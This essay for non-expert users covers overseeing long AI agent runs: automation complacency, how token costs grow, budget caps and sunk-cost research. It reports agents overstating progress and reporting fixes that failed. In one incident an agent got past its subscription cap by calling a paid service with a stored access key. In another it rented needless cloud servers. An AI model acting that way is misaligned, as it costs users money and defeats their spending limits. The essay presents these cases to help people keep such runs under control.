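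The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block. From the second block on, people with the changing automation noticed significantly more of the faults that the computer had missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. Within the constant group, detection did not differ significantly between people whose automation missed seven faults per block and people whose automation missed two. The automation's predictability seems to have dulled their attention more than its reliability did.

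In the final 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The constant group improved but still did not catch up with the other group.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported in 1993 that a difference in fault detection between automation with constant reliability and automation with changing reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. The difference vanished when participants had only the gauges to watch, and everyone then detected faults very efficiently. The shop owner, however, will be serving customers while the agent works. If the finding carries over, 15 minutes spent only on checking may be more useful than a whole afternoon of glancing at the screen.

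Agents are often much better at some tasks than at others, but this may not make their users as watchful as the more alert group in the simulation. Participants there could see a gauge move whenever the computer missed a fault. When an agent fails silently, its user sees only successes, even if the quality of its work varies. Tan and colleagues call a hidden decline of this kind silent reliability degradation. The operator has to infer it from a few scattered errors while doing other work. The shop owner would face the same difficulty if an agent lost one of their instructions on the second day.

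Experience doesn't seem to protect people from complacency. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects both beginners and experts, and that simple practice doesn't remove it. It also concludes that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated aid even when it is wrong. Similarly, Dissanayake and colleagues found that frequent users of agents were no better at catching defects. Participants in that study did improve sharply in the second round, but they had just seen specific evidence of their own mistakes, and nobody tested whether the improvement lasted.

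*Situation awareness*

Supervisors also lose track of what is going on. Situation awareness means knowing a system's current state well enough to understand it and anticipate what comes next. Dissanayake and colleagues cite earlier work showing that heavy automation can leave people "out of the loop", less able to understand the system or step in. In one automated navigation experiment, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the automation failed. The probable cause was that they had received information passively instead of working with it.

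Bainbridge wrote that operators who controlled a plant by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once has no time for this and acts on minimal information. The shop owner is in that position if they open the trace on the second evening and find a question about whether to keep the old stock codes. They can answer in ten seconds, but they may not know that the agent started using those codes to match photographs that morning.

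Bainbridge also explained how automation can hide a gradual problem. A control system that keeps compensating for a fault holds the readings steady, so the trend does not become apparent until the system can no longer cope. Agents can hide trouble similarly. If the catalogue agent filled gaps with typical measurements, the row count would keep climbing at its usual pace. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A blank cell with a note would be much easier for the owner to notice than a plausible number.

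### Where the comparison with cockpits and control rooms fails

Pilots and plant operators watch gauges that stay in the same place and have known ranges. An agent's trace is a growing record of text, commands and screenshots, and the important line could be anywhere in it. In the classic vigilance experiments, people had too little to look at, whereas users of agents more often complain of having too much. The half-hour limit from those experiments therefore can't be taken as the time someone can usefully spend on a trace.

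This difference also helps the owner, because the catalogue's mistakes stay in the file, whereas a fault in the flight simulation disappeared after ten seconds whether or not anyone had noticed it. The owner doesn't have to be watching when the agent merges two mugs. They can check the listing the next morning, as long as the agent hasn't done anything irreversible by then.

Automation research also usually assumes a trained operator. Bainbridge worried that plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. A non-expert using an agent lacks the equivalent skills from the start. Complacency describes people who could detect a fault if they paid attention, as participants did very efficiently when they had only the gauges to watch. The shop owner might study the import file carefully for an hour and still not see that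 it encodes tax incorrectly, so reminding them to be vigilant would not help.

The most fundamental difference from control-room monitoring is that agents' work often has no agreed normal state. Control-room operators know what the readings should be. In the aquarium task, the ticket price changed from day to day, and the three participants who noticed wanted to handle it in different ways, none of them wrong. Bainbridge had already observed that a monitor needs to know what correct behaviour looks like, and that in some processes this changes over time. A plant can display the expected values for each stage, but a catalogue's owner would have to decide what they expect and write it down, preferably before seeing 1,500 finished products that could influence their opinion.

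This also limits what the two new studies can show about drift. Dissanayake and colleagues gave participants fixed written requirements, and the defect was already there when they began to check. In their last two studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to judge runs that had already ended. Neither team had people follow a run as it slowly departed from a request. Someone following such a run would have to notice small changes from one day to the next while their idea of the result was changing too. They would probably do worse than the participants who fixed 39% of the silent defects, but no one has yet tested this.

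## What does the money spent say about progress?

The shop owner doesn't need technical knowledge to read the $90 charge on the account. The figure is more reliable than most of the agent's progress reports because it comes from the provider's billing system. But the charge depends on how much text the model has processed, which is only loosely related to how much of the catalogue is finished.

### How the bill builds up

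The model processes the record again on each call, so a step can keep adding to the bill long after it has ended. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for calculating this effect when joining two stretches of a run. If the first stretch adds *g* tokens to the record and the second calls the model *n* times, the second stretch processes an extra *n* × *g* tokens. Suppose the catalogue agent reads suppliers' pages that add 50,000 tokens to the record, then calls the model 100 more times. Unless compaction removes those pages, the model processes another 5 million tokens, which cost about $1 at Claude Fable 5.2's price for cached text.

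Cached text can make up most of the bill, even at its low price. exe.dev's *expensively quadratic* breaks down an ordinary programming conversation that cost $12.93. Cached text accounted for half the cost when the conversation reached 27,500 tokens, and 87% by the end. In a newer example, Alderson calculates in *Watch out for cache read costs* that cached text alone would cost $16.31 in a 100-turn run with Claude Opus 5.

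Spending can therefore speed up while the agent works at a constant pace. Suppose each pass adds 800 input tokens and 200 output tokens. At Fable 5.2's prices, these new tokens cost 1.44 cents on every pass, but reprocessing the record costs 2 cents at pass 100 and 10 cents at pass 500. The first $50 buys about 640 passes, and the next $50 buys only about 290. Compaction shortens the record and makes each pass cheaper, so spending can also slow down without any change in the work.

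*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents were doing as their costs rose. The researchers had eight models try to fix 500 real bugs in open-source software, four times each. In the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached text was the largest cost at every stage. About 40% of the passes went on setting up and exploring the code, so users can reasonably expect to spend money before seeing many results. In one run that the researchers traced step by step, the cost jumped when the agent opened new files, ran tests or wrote scripts, so a sudden rise in spending can come from useful work.

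### Why the same task can cost more the second time

Bai and colleagues found that one run could use up to 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task, but differences that large were rare. On average, the most expensive of a model's four runs on a task cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Costs varied more on expensive tasks than on cheap ones.

The cost of the catalogue job might vary less, because products that are cheap to process and products that are expensive to process would partly cancel out over 4,000 rows. But some of the agent's decisions affect every row. If it decides to open each supplier's page twice, the whole job costs more, and the owner has no second run to compare it with.

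Spending more did not reliably improve the result. When the researchers ranked each task's four runs by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest but did not improve with higher spending. In the more expensive runs, agents went back to view and edit the same files much more often. A non-expert can check whether the same file names keep appearing in the trace, although an agent sometimes has good reason to return to a file.

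Models also tended to use more tokens on the 100 tasks that all eight failed than on the 230 that all eight solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about 2 million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that agents can't reliably recognise when a task is too hard for them, so they keep trying. High spending is a reason to suspect trouble, but it can mean the agent is making progress on a difficult task.

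A person's sense of how hard a task is doesn't always predict how many tokens an agent will use on it. Experts estimated how long each repair task would take a professional developer. Of the tasks they put at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task they put at over an hour. Of the tasks they put at over an hour, 11.1% used fewer tokens than the average task they put at under 15 minutes.

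None of the eight models is newer than early 2026, and the agents worked only on software repairs, without any user, so the exact ratios may not apply to current agents or to runs of several days. Costs also differed between models. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used an average of over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5, so if the owner switches models halfway through the catalogue, the first day's spending becomes a poor guide to the second day's.

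### Forecasting the cost

Bai and colleagues also asked each agent to estimate its token use before it started. The agent could inspect the files and run preliminary commands, but could not attempt the repair. The best correlation between estimates and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which means those estimates accounted for about 15% of the variation (0.39²). All the models underestimated their use, especially of input tokens.

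In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests of newer agents, most forecasts of running time were too long. An owner who asks an agent to forecast both time and price could therefore get a time that is too long and a price that is too low. Estimating the price also costs money. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate cost about a third as much as the task itself. It cost more than twice as much as the task for two older Claude models, and less than 6% as much for GPT-5.2.

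Forecasts improve once a run is under way. Ouyang and colleagues trained small statistical models on records of finished runs and used them to update a forecast after each call to the agent's model. They tested the method on 240 tasks with six agent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. At the start of a task, it was on average slightly worse than the best competing method. Once the agent had completed some calls, the method's average error was 27.8% lower than the best competitor's.

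For GPT-5.4 on software repairs, forecasts of token use made at the start of a run were typically off by 144,000 tokens, while forecasts of the remaining use made during the run were typically off by 80,000. Some of that drop is automatic, because less remains to be forecast as a run goes on, but the best competing method was still off by 115,000 during the run.

The researchers also replayed recorded runs to see how the forecasts could help control a budget. Their method used 21.3% fewer tokens than giving every run the same fixed budget, and just as many runs finished. A run that finishes hasn't necessarily succeeded, and nobody has yet tested whether users make better decisions with these forecasts.

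The shop owner has no archive of past runs, but the first 1,500 products can serve a similar purpose. They cost an average of 6 cents each, which gave the earlier estimate of $240 for the whole catalogue. If the latest 100 cost 9 cents each, the remaining 2,500 would cost $225 at that rate, bringing the total to $315, which is over budget. The owner would then have a reason to find out what changed. The record may have grown, the products may be harder, or the agent may be redoing products it had already finished.

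The owner needed a count of finished products as well as the meter to see this. A meter shows how quickly the budget is going and whether a run has become unusually expensive, but not whether the work is correct or how much remains, since a necessary check and a pointless loop both use tokens. Low spending isn't reassuring either, because an agent that skips half the supplier pages will also spend less.

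A meter is more useful when the user can also see results. In *Codex has become almost unusable for me*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes watching their usage allowance fall from 100% to 10% during one fairly small task. The agent kept reporting fixes that didn't work, and the user stopped it. The falling allowance showed how much usage the attempts consumed, but the user knew the fixes were failing from looking at the results.

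### Can an agent manage its own budget?

An agent has more information about its work than the user does, which is one reason to tell it the budget and let it economise. Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* describes several attempts to do this. Ramp sells spending software to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in finding that agents need outside control.

Its main tests gave GPT-5.4 a budget of 50,000 tokens for each software repair. The prompt included a running count and a warning that the task would fail if the agent exceeded the budget. In more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, no agent mentioned the budget. Token use and success rates barely changed. Grading the agents on how few tokens they used had no visible effect, and in over 5,000 turns no agent used a tool for requesting more.

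Ramp then made the agent choose between extending its budget and ending the run. The agent approved the extension 97% of the time when the instructions presented it as the default, and 79% when they presented the two options neutrally. This 18-point difference is better evidence of poor judgement than the high approval rates, because only the presentation of the choice had changed, not the state of the work. An agent that has been told to finish a task has little reason to stop, so high approval rates alone don't show poor judgement.

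Ramp next had a separate model decide whether to extend a run's budget. The model saw the task, the tokens used, the changed files, and the tests and commands the agent had run, but not the agent's opinion of its own work. Ramp chose 100 runs that had reached their limit, half of which would succeed with more budget. The model scored one point for extending a run that succeeded, none for extending one that failed, and half a point for stopping. It should therefore have extended a run whenever the chance of success was above 50%.

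| What the separate model knew | Correct decisions, across six models |
|---|---|
| The state of the work only | 49–67% |
| Also that about half of such runs succeed | 52–62% |
| Also a "colleague's" wrong advice | 6–52% |
| Also a "colleague's" correct advice | 64–100% |
| Also the task's actual chance of success | 100% |

Given only the state of the work, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did clearly better than the 50% a coin toss would get, and the other four models did not. All six could do the arithmetic when they had the right probability, so their difficulty was in judging how the work was going, which non-experts also find difficult.

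Ramp attributes some of the errors to optimism, but its published accuracy figures don't support its claim that four of the six models approved almost every extension. GPT-5.4 was right about 58% of the runs worth extending and 40% of the runs worth stopping, so it approved 58% of the first group and 60% of the second, or about 59% overall. The other three approved between 53% and 56%.

The colleague's advice had a much larger and more worrying effect. GPT-5.4 Mini made 98% of its decisions correctly with good advice and 6% with bad advice. If the catalogue agent asks for another $50 because it is "nearly finished", a second model that reads this message might be swayed in the same way, although Ramp didn't test this. The experiments support Ramp's case for controlling spending outside the agent, but they also suggest that another AI model is a poor choice for the job unless it has good evidence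 about the chance of success.

### Meters, alerts and hard caps

Spending controls can look alike on a settings page but behave differently. A meter displays spending, and an alert sends a message when spending reaches a chosen amount. A hard cap, enforced from outside the agent, stops the run when spending reaches the limit. Many accounts also have an automatic top-up, which buys more credit whenever the balance runs low.

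| Setting | What happens at $300 | If the owner is asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Meter | The number keeps rising | Spending continues |
| Alert | The provider sends a message | Spending continues until someone reads it and acts |
| Hard cap | The provider refuses further requests | The run halts, finished or not |
| Automatic top-up | The provider charges the card for more credit | Spending continues |

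OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that requests continue after an alert. A monthly limit blocks requests only if the user also turns on the "Enforce a hard limit" option, and spending can slightly exceed the limit before the block takes effect.

A spending display can leave users unsure what happens at the limit. In *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a user of OpenAI's forum reported that the setting for changing the limit had disappeared, but a bar still compared spending with the limit. The user couldn't tell whether reaching the limit would stop anything.

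### Runaway bills in 2026

*A loop and an automatic top-up*

In *AI makes mistakes, too*, the technology journalist Reed Albergotti (2026) describes finding in July, after two weeks in Europe, that OpenAI had been charging $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times. The charges came from a Codex agent running on a computer at home. Albergotti, who is not a software developer, had asked it to revive an ambitious project, and it had gone into a loop, repeatedly reviewing the same data.

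Albergotti hadn't been checking the agent because of poor connections while travelling, and had never set a limit on the top-ups. The bill came to just under $500 across roughly 100 charges, each small enough to pass for an ordinary purchase. Nothing in the account suggests that the agent or OpenAI sent a warning, and there was no refund.

Technical skill doesn't prevent this. *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Branden Jenkins, a software executive who builds agents, spent $1,000 in a weekend. The account automatically added $1,000 each time it ran out, and Jenkins noticed only when he glanced at a usage dashboard over dinner.

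A subscription allowance can act as a hard cap on spending. In *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop*, Doom666, a beginner with very little coding knowledge, describes leaving an agent to make a small change to a website overnight. Doom666 woke to find the weekly allowance gone and the change unfinished. The agent had spent about nine hours planning the same steps, compacting its record and planning them again.

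This was the same kind of failure as Albergotti's, but the loss stopped at one week's allowance. Reaching the limit did not show Doom666 what was wrong. After the allowance reset, Doom666 resumed the task in the same chat, watched the trace more closely and soon recognised the loop. A new chat finished the change quickly.

*A limit on the wrong account*

A developer's bill from the same month shows how an agent can get around a cap. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, dev112 (2026) describes dividing a large image and video job among ten Codex sessions that ran on a subscription. One session used up its allowance and displayed a notice that it had reached the limit. But the agent had written programs that continued the work through a separate service that charges by the token, using an access key stored in its working folder.

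The developer, dev112, told the agent to continue until the job was complete. The instructions prohibited one other way of using ChatGPT but didn't mention the paid service, because dev112 had never considered that the agent might use it. The agent wrote programs that made 1,917 requests to this service in one day, using 62.2 million tokens at a cost of about $453. Codex's request log didn't include these requests because they came from the programs, and dev112 discovered them on the billing dashboard.

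The account had a $600 spending limit with alerts at 80% and 100%, yet the July bill came to $812.47. The limit evidently worked only as an alert. Based on OpenAI's documentation, one possible reason is that nobody had turned on hard enforcement, but the developer's description doesn't establish whether that option was available at the time. The subscription allowance did work as a hard cap, but only on subscription usage.

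*A bill that wasn't for tokens*

The largest of these bills was mostly for rented computers. In May, someone asked an agent to index DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise internet engineering, and gave the agent access to an Amazon cloud account. Lan Tian (2026) documented the episode from the network's side in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent chose five powerful servers for a job that members of the network thought a $5-a-month machine could handle. It then created the whole setup several times.

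The operator stopped the agent after about a day, when charges appeared on their card. The bill was $6,531.30, which Amazon later reduced to $1,894. A token meter could have shown normal usage throughout, because it doesn't count server costs.

A spending alert might have come too late. Kelly, writing for Waxell, which sells controls for agents, notes that Amazon updates its budget information at most three times a day, typically every 8 to 12 hours. Kelly adds that the public record doesn't show whether the operator had set an alert. InfoQ recommends setting alerts for the launch of large servers, which Amazon records within minutes, instead of waiting for the cost to appear.

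### Limiting the loss on a single run

All these users eventually noticed the spending themselves, from a card charge, an empty allowance or a dashboard. A shop owner who is asleep when a loop begins needs a control that works without them. They could buy $300 of credit and switch off automatic top-ups, or give the catalogue its own project with a hard limit. An OpenAI project limit applies only to requests billed to that project, so reaching it wouldn't interrupt the shop's other AI services. The owner would also have to keep the agent from spending money in other ways, such as through access keys, cloud accounts or saved cards.

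Some agents now have a budget for each run. *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes one that adds up the tokens used by a run's main agent and its subagents, gives reminders at chosen thresholds, and stops the work when the budget runs out. Codex previously had no shared count, even when several subagents used tokens at once. Ramp's results suggest that reminders to the agent may do little, which makes the stop the more important part.

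A hard cap limits what the owner can lose, but it stops a run that is one dollar from finishing as well as a run that is making no progress. If the catalogue run stops at $300 with 3,600 products finished, the owner still has to find out whether those products are usable and what the last 400 would cost. They then have to decide whether to continue, knowing they have already spent $300.

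## Do people keep paying for a failing run because they have already paid?

When the hard cap stops the catalogue run, the owner's $300 is a sunk cost, because no later decision can recover it. If another $40 would turn 3,600 finished products into a catalogue worth $500 to the shop, the owner should pay it, just as they should if the first 3,600 had been free. If the file won't load and repairing it would cost more than the catalogue is worth, they should stop.

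The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to let past spending influence such a decision anyway. Escalation of commitment is a broader term for putting more into a course of action, for any reason, despite evidence that it is failing.

### The original experiments

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a company with falling profits. Half chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research. The other half were told that a predecessor had made the choice. All the students then saw five years of either good or bad results and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

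Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million, while the other three groups gave the previously funded division about $9 million on average. The first investment was $10 million in every case, so the experiment showed an effect of responsibility for the failed choice, not of the amount already spent.

Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested past spending more directly in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). In one scenario, an airline company has spent $10 million on a plane that radar can't detect. The project is 90% complete when a competitor starts selling a faster and cheaper one. 85% of participants said the company should spend the last 10% of the budget on finishing its plane. When the company had spent nothing yet, only 17% said it should put its last $1 million into such a plane.

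In an experiment with real money, people buying season tickets at a university theatre were randomly assigned to pay the full $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, those who paid full price attended an average of 4.1 plays, compared with 3.3 in both discount groups. The difference faded in the second half, so a payment's influence may weaken with time.

### Is it the money?

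In the plane scenario, the company that has spent $10 million is also 90% of the way to a finished plane, so people might continue because the plane is nearly finished rather than because of the money already spent. In 1993, Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied the amount spent and the degree of completion independently. Completion strongly affected people's willingness to continue, while the amount spent had little effect.

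This matters for agents because their interfaces and messages are full of completion figures. An owner may keep paying more because "3,600 of 4,000 products finished" than because of the $300 already on the bill. Being close to the end is a good reason to continue if it's true, since less work remains. But agents often overstate their progress, and the last 400 products may be the ones with no supplier page.

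People may also continue because they hope for a late success. Arkes and Blumer found that people who had already invested in a project rated its chances higher than people who had not. This makes the effect harder for people to notice in themselves. The owner of a run may sincerely believe they are continuing because the next attempt will probably work, without realizing that the money already spent has made them more optimistic.

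Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, point to several causes of escalation. According to the essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, the causes identified in a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues include protecting one's image, conflicts between a decision-maker's interests and an employer's, and a lack of information or alternatives. Some of these are mistakes, and others are sensible responses to a bad situation. A 2005 meta-analysis found that sunk costs were a particular problem in software projects.

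The same essay argues that people more readily keep putting money into a failing project when someone else is paying. An employee who commissioned a run on the company's account could lose face by stopping it and would save none of their own money. The shop owner has less reason to protect their image, unless they have already told staff that the new shop will open on Monday.

### A large study with a small effect

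The effect of past spending alone may be much weaker than the plane scenario suggests. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, point out that a higher price can also make people think a product is better, which could explain why they use it more. They designed an online experiment with 1,806 people to rule out this explanation.

In one experiment, participants bought a ticket for a paid task, counting zeros in rows of digits. They knew the ticket might cost $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50, but learned the actual price only after buying it, so they couldn't infer anything about the task from the price. They could stop whenever they liked, and worked for an average of 13.8 minutes. Paying $2 more kept them working for only about 1.1 minutes longer, a difference barely distinguishable from no effect.

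The researchers expected price to matter mainly when it left people with a net loss. Suppose someone normally counts until another minute would earn less than the effort is worth to them. The ticket price doesn't affect when they stop, because it is the same whether they stop now or later. But someone who hates being behind might value each cent twice as much until they have earned back the ticket, and so would keep counting for less money per minute. A higher price would then change behaviour only if it moved people from feeling ahead to feeling behind. The effect of price was too small to show whether this happened.

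The researchers also varied how long people had to wait before skipping an advertisement on YouTube, in an experiment covering 11,328 videos. Time spent on an advertisement is a sunk cost too, but a longer wait made more people leave before the video began and didn't make people watch more of the video overall. Earlier field experiments with water purification, mosquito nets and extra tutorials also found no sunk-cost effect, although one in Ecuador found better attendance at schools where families had paid for the uniform.

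These studies varied small costs and measured how much people used something they had bought. No participant had to decide whether to rescue a failing project they had chosen, so the studies don't refute Staw's result. But they do suggest that having already spent a few dollars, with nothing else at stake, won't keep most users from stopping a bad run.

### When persistence is sensible

Someone who keeps paying may also be right to do so. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* cites a 2007 argument by the economist Preston McAfee and colleagues that past investment is often informative about the future. If a project needs an unknown amount of money, the amount already spent helps predict how much more it will need. Past spending would be uninformative only if the chance of finishing at the next step never changed.

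Suppose a catalogue file won't load because of one faulty row, which is equally likely to be in any of ten batches, and each attempt checks one batch. The first attempt has a 10% chance of finding it. After eight failures only two batches remain, so the next attempt has a 50% chance. Giving up then would waste the work of ruling out the other eight.

Now suppose that half of all loading faults are ones the agent can't fix, and that it has a 50% chance per attempt of fixing the rest. The first attempt succeeds 25% of the time. Each failure makes it more likely that the fault is one the agent can't fix, so the chance that the next attempt will work falls to about 17% after one failure and under 6% after three. In this case, eight failures are a strong reason to stop.

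In both examples, the failures matter because of what the user can learn from them, which would be the same if they had cost nothing. The two situations can look identical on the screen to a non-expert, because an agent may report "I found the problem" eight times in either.

Switching also takes time, because a freelancer would need to understand the catalogue and a new run would have to read the suppliers' pages again. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* adds that someone who always switches to the most promising new option may never finish anything, especially if new projects always look better than they turn out to be.

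### Thirty-one error messages in a row

*Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-documented case of someone persisting with a stuck agent. The study covers seven recorded sessions, with 254 prompts in total, in which people built software mostly by instructing an AI model. One participant, who was not a professional programmer, worked with Claude Code for almost five hours without opening a code file. Over about an hour, this person sent 31 consecutive prompts containing only error messages.

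The streamer was frustrated and had doubts, but said, "I assume the AI knows what it's doing." They didn't understand a term in the error message and envied senior developers, who would recognise it. They spent more than half of the session waiting for the agent.

Chou and colleagues counted how often people "rolled the dice," meaning they repeated an earlier aim in a new prompt without adding any information, for instance by rewording the request or pasting the same error again. The two people who relied most on AI, one of them a professional programmer, did this in nearly 40% of their prompts. Most of the others did it in less than 20%. One experienced person often returned to the same problem but added a new guess or technical detail each time.

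Pasting an error message can be worthwhile if the message is new, because the agent may have fixed one fault and uncovered the next, and it can use the message to find that fault. Seeing the same message for the fifth time is a much worse sign. Users can tell whether a message has changed even if they don't understand it.

Repeated requests are common beyond this case. Students in *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches when Solving Natural Language Programming* (2026) said they fed errors back to the model, although some traced the faulty code instead. In *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, Geng, Mulla and colleagues (2025) watched 19 students build web applications and found that beginners' prompts were less likely than advanced students' to include relevant context. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, non-developers, novices and professionals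 all agreed that prompting again was a normal part of the process. One experienced developer in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* recalled trying perhaps 30 times to get an animated web banner right.

None of this shows a sunk-cost effect. The streamer may have continued because of the hours already invested, because one more prompt always seemed likely to fix the problem, because people were watching, or because they didn't know what else to do. A study would have to vary what people had already spent, while keeping the run's chance of success the same, to separate these explanations. In Anthropic's data on troubled sessions, novices gave up more often than other users, but this doesn't settle the question either because the data don't show what those users had spent.

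Stopping could be harder with a stuck agent than in the classic experiments, because the user faces dozens of small decisions rather than the single large one that Arkes and Blumer's participants faced. Another prompt might cost 20 cents and take two minutes, so no single prompt looks like a decision to spend another evening on the problem.

### What another attempt is worth

Repeated repairs tend to lose effectiveness quickly, at least in tests of older models. In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) gave 18 models short programming exercises and let them try again whenever their code failed. They fitted the results to the curve E(t) = E₀e^(−λt), where E₀ is the effectiveness of the first attempt, t is the number of repair attempts and λ is the rate of decline. Effectiveness halves every ln 2 ÷ λ attempts.

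Among the models that best fitted the curve, the half-life ranged from about half an attempt for GPT-3.5 Turbo to one and a half for Qwen2.5-Coder. Most models lost 60–80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. Adnan and Kuhn also cite an earlier system that was allowed 20 attempts, the last 15 of which added only 2.4% in total.

Part of the decline occurs because models fix the easier faults first, leaving the hard ones for later attempts. The failed attempts in the conversation may also keep a model on an approach that isn't working. Adnan and Kuhn tested this by clearing the conversation and starting again from the original problem, and report that a well-timed fresh start can restore some of the lost effectiveness. The streamer instead stayed in the same conversation, and each of the 31 prompts added another failure to it.

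These numbers are out of date. Even in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 94% of the exercises on the first attempt and the rest after repairs, which left too few failures to fit a curve. Current agents run and repair their own code many times before they reply, so one message from a user may set off a dozen attempts. No comparable figures exist for today's agents on long jobs. If the pattern still holds, a user who is told "fixed" for the third time is further along the curve than they realise.

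### The experiment nobody has finished

There is little direct evidence on whether people keep paying for a failing agent run because they have already paid. The closest study is a registered trial, *Production with and by AI* (John Conlon, 2026), in which participants design three small web games with a coding agent. Each game takes three rounds, and in each round the participant sends one message and the agent rewrites the game. Throughout, participants state how much they would pay to keep designing instead of giving up. They also predict what other participants would pay to play the result.

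The first experiment recruited 297 people, and Conlon later added another for up to 180 people with creative jobs. Data collection was due to end on September 30, 2026, but no results are public.

Those results should show whether people value another round at more than it adds to the game's value. A designer who would pay $1 for a round that adds only 10 cents to the game's value to players may be over-optimistic, or may just enjoy designing, which the trial also measures. The trial won't show whether past spending is responsible, because it doesn't vary how much participants have already spent. A small change could test this, by randomly charging some participants more than others for the first two rounds and seeing whether they then pay more for the third.

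Three rounds on a web game also involve much less commitment than a three-day run on a catalogue. Someone overseeing the longer run may have told colleagues about it, arranged their week around it and turned down other help. The older research on responsibility would predict that people in this position are more likely to continue a failing run, but nobody has yet tested this with agents.

### Would an AI model give better advice?

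The owner might ask a model whether to continue, hoping that pride won't bias its answer. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on Staw's task and three variations, for a total of 6,500 trials. When the model had chosen the failing division itself, it gave that division an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million, about a third of what Staw's students gave. When the division it chose had done well, it gave $14.41 million. The model gave slightly less to a failing division it had chosen than to one someone else had chosen.

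In a second study, the model advised an executive who had made the first investment. It supported none of the 500 proposals to reinvest in a failing division. But it also supported only 5.6% of proposals to reinvest in a successful division, and it supported 86% of proposals to move money away from one. An adviser that opposes nearly all reinvestment will avoid escalation even if it judges the divisions' prospects poorly.

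The other two variations seem more alarming but are weaker evidence. Pairs of models reportedly escalated in 99.2% of cases when they deliberated as equals and in 46.2% when one was in charge. However, the published figures conflict. One division's average share of the money is listed as 46% in one group and 99% in the other, but only 49% overall, which is impossible with groups of equal size.

In the last variation, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over two decades, held stock options tied to it and was going through a divorce. It gave that division 69% of the money. No comparison group received the same figures without the life story, and an executive with those options might rationally favour the division out of self-interest.

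Most newer studies also find that models resist the basic effect. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B under 12 conditions, which included naming the experiment in the prompt and giving the model an agreeable personality. Mentioning past investment changed the share of decisions to continue by less than two percentage points in every condition, compared with Bose's benchmark of about 35 points for people. But the prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, and the owner would be asking the model because they don't know that.

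Past spending can also affect a model that still gives the right answer. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. In all 2,000 trials, Jev chose not to invest. Yet mentioning earlier spending raised the probability it gave to investing from 1% to 6–7% in Arkes and Blumer's original task, and from zero to about 9% in an adapted version. A shift of this size doesn't change the choice when the case against investing is overwhelming, but it could change a close decision.

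The owner can lower this risk by leaving the $300 out of the question and asking only about the remaining work, its likely cost and its value. But this doesn't supply the missing facts, so even a model unaffected by sunk costs may be unable to predict whether the catalogue will load. Most of the models in Ramp's tests were poor at judging which runs deserved more budget.

### Remedies tested on people

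Setting a limit in advance is one of the better-supported remedies. In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people put less into a losing course of action if they had first set a minimum result below which they would change course. The shop owner could decide before the run to pay for a second day only if 500 products have loaded correctly by the end of the first.

Spending limits also help people stop, but they can make people stop too early. Chip Heath showed in 1995 that people often set a mental budget for a project and quit when they reach it, even if a little more money would clearly pay off. In Heath's experiments, people kept putting money in mainly when they had set no budget or when the costs were hard to track. Both conditions can easily arise with agents, as they did for Albergotti, who had set no limit and missed about 100 small charges.

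Handing the decision to someone else removes the personal responsibility that Staw identified. Students who inherited a failing investment put less into it than those who had made it. Staw and two colleagues later found the same tendency outside the laboratory, in nine years of records from 132 Californian banks, which were more likely to acknowledge and write off bad loans after senior managers had left. New managers may have had other reasons, such as wanting to blame losses on their predecessors, so the records are less conclusive than the experiment.

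For a small business, the fresh decision-maker could be a partner or friend who had no part in commissioning the run. They would need to see the product and the remaining cost, preferably before they hear how much the owner has spent. Even without technical skill, they can ask why the file still won't load, but they can't supply expertise that both they and the owner lack.

People can also evade safeguards of this kind. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* cites a study of a bank that tried to curb escalation among its loan officers by monitoring them more closely, or replacing them, when a borrower's risk rating worsened. This helped overall, but officers became reluctant to record worse ratings. A limit based on the agent's own count of finished products has a similar weakness, because the agent supplies the number that determines whether its run continues. The owner would do better to tie the limit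 to the bill and to a test import that they run themselves.

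## What has project management learned about judging unfinished work?

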